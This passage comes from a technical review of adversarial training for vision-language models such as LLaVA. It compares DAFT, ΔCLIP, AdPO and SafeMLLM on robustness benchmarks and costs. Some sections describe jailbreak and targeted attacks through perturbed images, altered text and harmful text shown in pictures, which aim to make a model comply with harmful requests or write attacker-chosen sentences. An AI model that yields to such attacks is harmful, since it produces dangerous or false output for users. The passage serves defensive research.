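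Suppose a correct caption has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. An attack that lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.001 raises the loss by about 6.2, and the model will probably name the wrong animal. An attack that lowers all ten probabilities to 0.27 raises the loss by about the same amount, but the model may only reword the caption.

What counts as a failure depends on the task. Captions can be partly right, so researchers score them with CIDEr, which has no natural threshold for a successful attack. A question such as "What colour is the bus?" has a short answer that is usually right or wrong. A targeted attack succeeds if the model writes one particular sentence, such as a false news report. When a user asks for something harmful, the model should refuse, and an attack succeeds if it complies. Raising the loss on the refusal is not enough to achieve this, because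 the model may write meaningless text instead.

### Training the image encoder alone

DAFT, the method in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, adds captions to FARE's loss, much as QT-AFT does. If x′ is the attacked image, t⁺ its own caption and t⁻ the wrong caption in the batch that fits x′ best, the loss is

$$\max\left(\cos(\phi_\theta(x'),\psi(t^-)) - \cos(\phi_\theta(x'),\psi(t^+)) + a,\; 0\right) + \gamma\left\|\phi_\theta(x')-\phi_0(x)\right\|_2^2$$

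with a = 0.2 and γ = 0.5. The left-hand term is zero only if the right caption beats the best wrong one by at least 0.2. With similarities of 0.22 and 0.15, for example, it is 0.13. The right-hand term is FARE's. PGD raises the whole loss, and the update to the image encoder lowers it.

As with classifiers, an attack with K steps adds K passes through the network to each update, so the update takes K + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training. DAFT uses ten steps at 4/255, which makes eleven passes per update. These run only through CLIP, and two A100 GPUs were enough for training on COCO's captioned photographs.

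The paper reports 162 seconds per batch of 64 images, compared with 159 for FARE. Both figures look far too high, since Waseda and colleagues needed only about ten hours on one A100 to fine-tune a smaller encoder on ImageNet. The ratio is more believable and implies that captions add about 2% to training time.

The next table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder. COCO scores use the CIDEr metric, and VQAv2 is a set of questions about pictures. The researchers first ran 100 attack steps in half precision on each of 1,000 samples, then ran a full-precision attack on the samples that had withstood the first.

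| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO at 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.6 | 4.1 | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| TeCoA | 90.9 | 32.9 | 61.4% | 30.7% |
| FARE | 107.8 | 45.2 | 67.6% | 33.0% |
| DAFT | 105.3 | 48.1 | 66.7% | 34.5% |

DAFT's lead over FARE is small, and DAFT does slightly worse on clean images. Chance alone can easily move a score on 1,000 questions by 1.5 points. DAFT's captioning lead under attack is 2.9 points on COCO but 1.2 on Flickr30k, perhaps because DAFT was trained on COCO's human-written captions.

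Tuning may also explain part of DAFT's lead. With attacks at 2/255, DAFT's average caption score was 41.5, compared with 39.2 for the FARE term alone. DAFT's score ranged from 38.3 to 41.5 depending on γ, and the paper recommends the value that did best in these tests. Replacing captions with class labels lowered the score to 26.3, so the kind of text matters much more than the exact value of γ.

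When training used the worst-fitting wrong caption instead of the best-fitting one, average zero-shot accuracy under attack fell to 0.2%. The paper suggests that the caption term became too easy and stopped the model from adapting. That isn't enough to explain the drop, because even if the caption term were zero, FARE's term would remain, and training with that term alone reached 37.7%. Either the 0.2% run left out FARE's term or something else went wrong.

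### Training the whole chain

Wang, Xie and colleagues trained both halves of the model on attacked images. They first trained ΔCLIP's image encoder from the beginning on web images, with PGD raising CLIP's contrastive loss. They then tuned LLaVA on instructions while PGD changed the pixels to raise the loss on the correct answer's tokens:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\left(y_t\mid x+\delta,\,q,\,y_{<t}\right)\right]$$

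This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues with a written answer in place of a class label. ΔLLaVA uses the robust encoder with ordinary instruction tuning, while Δ²LLaVA uses adversarial training in both stages.

The first stage takes a lot of computation. For ΔCLIP, it took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI processors. The training schedule shows where the computation went. The encoder divides each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the last column assumes that the computation per pass is proportional to the number of patches.

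| Training samples | Image width | Patches | Attack steps | Passes per update | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.12 billion | 112 | 64 | 2 | 3 | 52% |
| 512 million | 224 | 256 | 3 | 4 | 28% |
| 128 million | 336 | 576 | 4 | 5 | 20% |

On this estimate, training with the attacks took about 3.5 times as much computation as the same schedule on clean images. Using four attack steps from the start would have raised the factor to five, so the curriculum of attack steps saved about 30% of the computation. Using small images early in training saved far more. Four-step attacks on full-size images throughout would have taken almost nine times as much computation as the actual schedule.

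Attacking a model during instruction tuning takes a lot of compute because every attack step has to pass through the language model, which at 7 billion parameters is more than 20 times the size of the ViT-L/14 encoder that DAFT trains. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore used only three attack steps at 4/255 or five at 8/255, so each update took four or six passes. They used LoRA to reduce the compute further. The five-step version took about 1.5 days on 32 A5000 processors, or roughly 1,150 processor-hours.

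| Version of LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO at 4/255 | COCO at 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2 at 4/255 | VQAv2 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP encoder | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| FARE encoder | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
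| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Against perturbations of 4/255, the encoder raises the COCO score by 47 points over FARE, and adversarial instruction tuning adds only four more. Tuning helps more against larger perturbations. On VQAv2 at 8/255, the stronger version adds 11.3 points but lowers the score on clean images by 5.3.

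The table's comparison with the original CLIP encoder favours ΔCLIP on clean questions, because ΔCLIP is larger and takes images 336 pixels wide. With images of that width, LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder scored 76.6% on VQAv2, compared with 75.9% for ΔLLaVA. The loss is still small, but a fairer baseline would be an encoder of ΔCLIP's size trained on the same data without attacks. It would also show how much of ΔCLIP's advantage over FARE on clean questions comes from size and data.

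ΔCLIP also preserves most of LLaVA's ability to tell what is in a picture. On POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present, LLaVA scored 85.9 with the original encoder, 84.8 with ΔCLIP and 77.8 with FARE. Training at 8/255 in the second stage lowered the ΔCLIP score slightly, to 83.0.

### When the attacker chooses the sentence

The benefit of the second stage is much clearer against targeted attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to make each model write one of six sentences, using ten images per sentence and 5,000 attack steps. At 4/255, the attack always succeeded with the original CLIP encoder and never with any of the robust models. At 16/255, a budget larger than any used in training, the models differed:

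| Version of LLaVA | Attack success | Caption score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA encoder | 26.7% | 21.9 |
| FARE encoder | 65.0% | 8.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 55.0% | 18.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 4/255 | 20.0% | 41.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 8/255 | 3.3% | 37.0 |

The success rate alone can be misleading, because a model that ignores the picture and writes something irrelevant also avoids the attacker's sentence. TeCoA resists the attack better than FARE or ΔLLaVA, but its captions are poor even at 4/255, with an average score of 65.2 compared with 121.1 for ΔLLaVA. Δ²LLaVA has fewer successful attacks and better captions. Each model was tested on only 60 images, so a 3.3% success rate is two successful attacks.

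At 16/255, the perturbations that worked against Δ²LLaVA were also easier to see, and some contained fragments of the attacker's sentence as visible writing, which a person might notice. A model that reads this writing is partly describing what is in the picture.

### Training a preference between answers

Preference optimisation is a common way to train language models on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, use it for adversarial training. PGD first perturbs the image in the same way as in FARE. The model then describes both images. Its answer to the clean image, y₊, is the preferred one, and its answer to the attacked image, y₋, is the rejected one. Training lowers

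$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x')}\right)$$

where π_θ is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the original model, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models agree and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63.

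This loss has no term that rewards a correct description of the attacked image. If the attack fails and the model describes both images correctly, the correct description becomes the rejected answer for the attacked image, and training lowers its probability. Liu and colleagues argue that the model doesn't change when the two samples are indistinguishable, but that requires both the images and the answers to look the same to the model.

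A further loss corrects this by training the model to give the clean answer to the attacked image. It multiplies the usual loss on each token, −log p, by the token's current probability p, which is treated as a constant. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a hundredth of the usual gradient. Liu and colleagues use this weighting to avoid overfitting, but it also gives the smallest weight to the tokens that the attack has damaged most.

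In most cases this correction should outweigh the problem with rejected answers. The preference loss pushes a rejected answer down with a weight of at most β = 0.1, while the further loss pushes each correct token up with a weight equal to that token's probability. The correction also helped in experiments, where robustness rose with the weight on the further loss until that weight reached about 1, and clean performance hardly changed.

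AdPO also departs from the min-max problem of robust optimisation, because PGD maximises the distance between image vectors while the update lowers losses on written answers. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the perturbation as fixed only if it maximises the same loss that the update lowers, so support for AdPO has to come from experiments. The advantage is that each attack step runs through only the image encoder.

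The update still needs a language model to generate and score the answers. To save computation, Liu and colleagues trained the encoder inside a small LVLM with a 450-million-parameter language model, then moved it to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They trained for two epochs on ImageNet with ten attack steps at 2/255, and describe the computation required as comparable to that of earlier methods. Each update makes ten passes through the encoder for the attack, then generates and compares two answers.

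| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO at 2/255 | COCO at 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2 at 2/255 | VQAv2 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| AGH-MAT | 110.5 | 57.2 | 29.9 | 71.5% | 36.2% | 24.5% |
| Path simplices | 111.5 | 55.8 | 32.6 | 71.0% | 38.4% | 26.1% |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 73.6% | 52.3% | 37.6% |

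AdPO loses almost no performance on clean images and has a large lead under attack. AGH-MAT and the path method of Dong, Koniusz and colleagues are only slightly better than FARE. The researchers trained every encoder at 2/255, which puts FARE at a disadvantage in the 4/255 columns. Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 40.9 on COCO at that budget and 102.4 on clean images, both lower than AdPO's scores.

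That comparison is reasonable because both papers report the same COCO scores for the original CLIP. This suggests that Liu and colleagues either tested the same images or copied the earlier figures. If they copied them, small differences in the attack could explain some of AdPO's lead, but hardly all of it.

LLaVA's projector is built for vectors like those of the original CLIP, so AdPO's high clean scores with a larger language model indicate that its vectors stayed close enough to CLIP's for the projector to work. In targeted attacks at 4/255, AdPO resisted all 100 attempts and FARE resisted 97, so this test barely separates them.

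### Comparing the gains

The three papers give very different scores for FARE on COCO at 4/255: 45.2, 52.8 and 31.0. They used different test images, and the FARE encoders had different training data or budgets. It is therefore safer to compare each method with the FARE encoder in its own paper:

| Difference from FARE | COCO, clean | COCO at 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
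| DAFT | −2.5 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +1.5 |
| AdPO | +5.4 | +16.6 | +1.9 | +14.6 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 4/255 | +9.8 | +51.6 | +7.4 | +34.4 |

Even these differences are only a rough guide, because AdPO's baseline was trained at 2/255 and the other two at 4/255. But the gap between 3 and 52 points is too large for such details to explain. A group with enough computing power would do best to train the encoder on attacked images from the start. For everyone else, AdPO has the better results of the two methods that need less computing, and DAFT adds little to FARE.

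All of these figures come from the groups that proposed the methods. The attacks were designed mainly to lower the likelihood of reference answers, and the "dog" example shows that such an attack can be partly wasted on phrasing. An attack on the words that determine an answer's meaning might lower every method's scores.

### Training against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. The attacker may alter the picture, the text or both. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proposes SafeMLLM, which trains against all three kinds of attack with a single kind of perturbation. It places eight adjustable vectors before the request, where a picture would normally go, and eight after it. The attack changes these vectors to make the model more likely to agree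 than refuse, and training then updates the model to make refusal the more likely response.

The update uses LoRA to change the language model and the component that connects it to the image encoder. The image encoder stays frozen. Each update follows 40 attack steps, so the attack and update together need about 41 passes. The short perturbation keeps the computation manageable, because a real picture would add hundreds of visual tokens to every pass.

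SafeMLLM took 38.7 seconds per round of attack and update on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, compared with 263.6 seconds when the attack perturbed an image directly. After training, neither resulting model was vulnerable to the image attack. Yin and colleagues trained each model for 250 rounds, which took about four hours on one A100.

They tested six models against attacks from earlier papers. The table shows the attacks' average success rates, where lower is better. The middle row is CAT, an existing method that trains only the language model, by perturbing its word vectors.

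| Training | Altered image | Altered text | Harmful text shown in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 64.0% | 81.2% | 35.0% |
| CAT | 19.8% | 26.0% | 18.7% |
| SafeMLLM | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Perturbed word vectors work well here as a substitute for attacks in both pictures and text, although they seemed a poor substitute for real typos when the goal was to keep CLIP's text encoder accurate. One reason may be that the model only has to learn to give the same response, a refusal, to all of these attacks, whereas an encoder has to recover the exact meaning of each altered input.

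The near-zero rates still call for some caution. Most tests used 100 requests or fewer, and even 100 failed attempts out of 100 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The tests of altered images and text also mostly use attacks with the same goal as the training attack, which is to get the model to start agreeing, so an attack with a different goal could be more successful.

A model can become safe by refusing everything, so SafeMLLM also trains on ordinary questions about images. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate the answers to 100 such questions from 1 to 10. Removing the ordinary examples from training lowered the score of the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 from 6.81 to 2.10 and that of InstructBLIP from 7.34 to 1.97, but LLaVA's score fell only from 7.45 to 7.29.

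With the full method, the ratings stayed close to those of the original models. However, the test questions came from the same dataset as the ordinary training examples. They would rarely show whether a model had started to refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as how to store medicines safely.

SafeMLLM's training also doesn't teach the model to recognise what attacked images show. A perturbation that makes the encoder encode a dog as a wolf could still produce a wrong caption, because the training targets harmful requests and a request for a caption isn't harmful. Someone who needs both kinds of protection would have to combine this training with a robust encoder.

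### Changing loss weights and changing attacks

E²AT, a 2025 jailbreak defence first called ProEAT, trains on attacks against both images and text. During training, it changes the relative weights of the loss on ordinary inputs and the loss on attacked ones, which is similar to changing β in TRADES. Raising the adversarial weight from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, makes the update respond more to the attacked examples, but PGD still searches within the same budget for the same number of steps. The attack does not become harder, so the reweighting is not a curriculum of increasingly strong attacks.

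DAFT, AdPO and SafeMLLM also keep the strength of their attacks fixed. ΔCLIP is the exception, but its attack became stronger only during encoder training. The attack's number of steps and budget stayed constant in the instruction tuning that produced Δ²LLaVA.

Some curricula designed for image classifiers would need changes to work on written answers. FOSC grows with the size of the loss gradient, and the loss on a caption sums over many tokens, so a single threshold would usually require a more complete attack on a long caption than on a one-word answer. Friendly Adversarial Training stops the attack soon after the prediction becomes wrong. This is easy to detect for a class label, but a written answer requires some way to judge whether "puppy" is still acceptable for "dog".

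An ε-schedule avoids both problems because it changes only the limit on pixel perturbations. A LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder would be a good test case. It collapsed completely when Wang, Xie and colleagues applied adversarial instruction tuning to it, although the same method worked with ΔCLIP. Ngnawé and colleagues had seen similar failures when they turned CLIP encoders into classifiers under a fixed perturbation limit, and raising the limit gradually prevented them.
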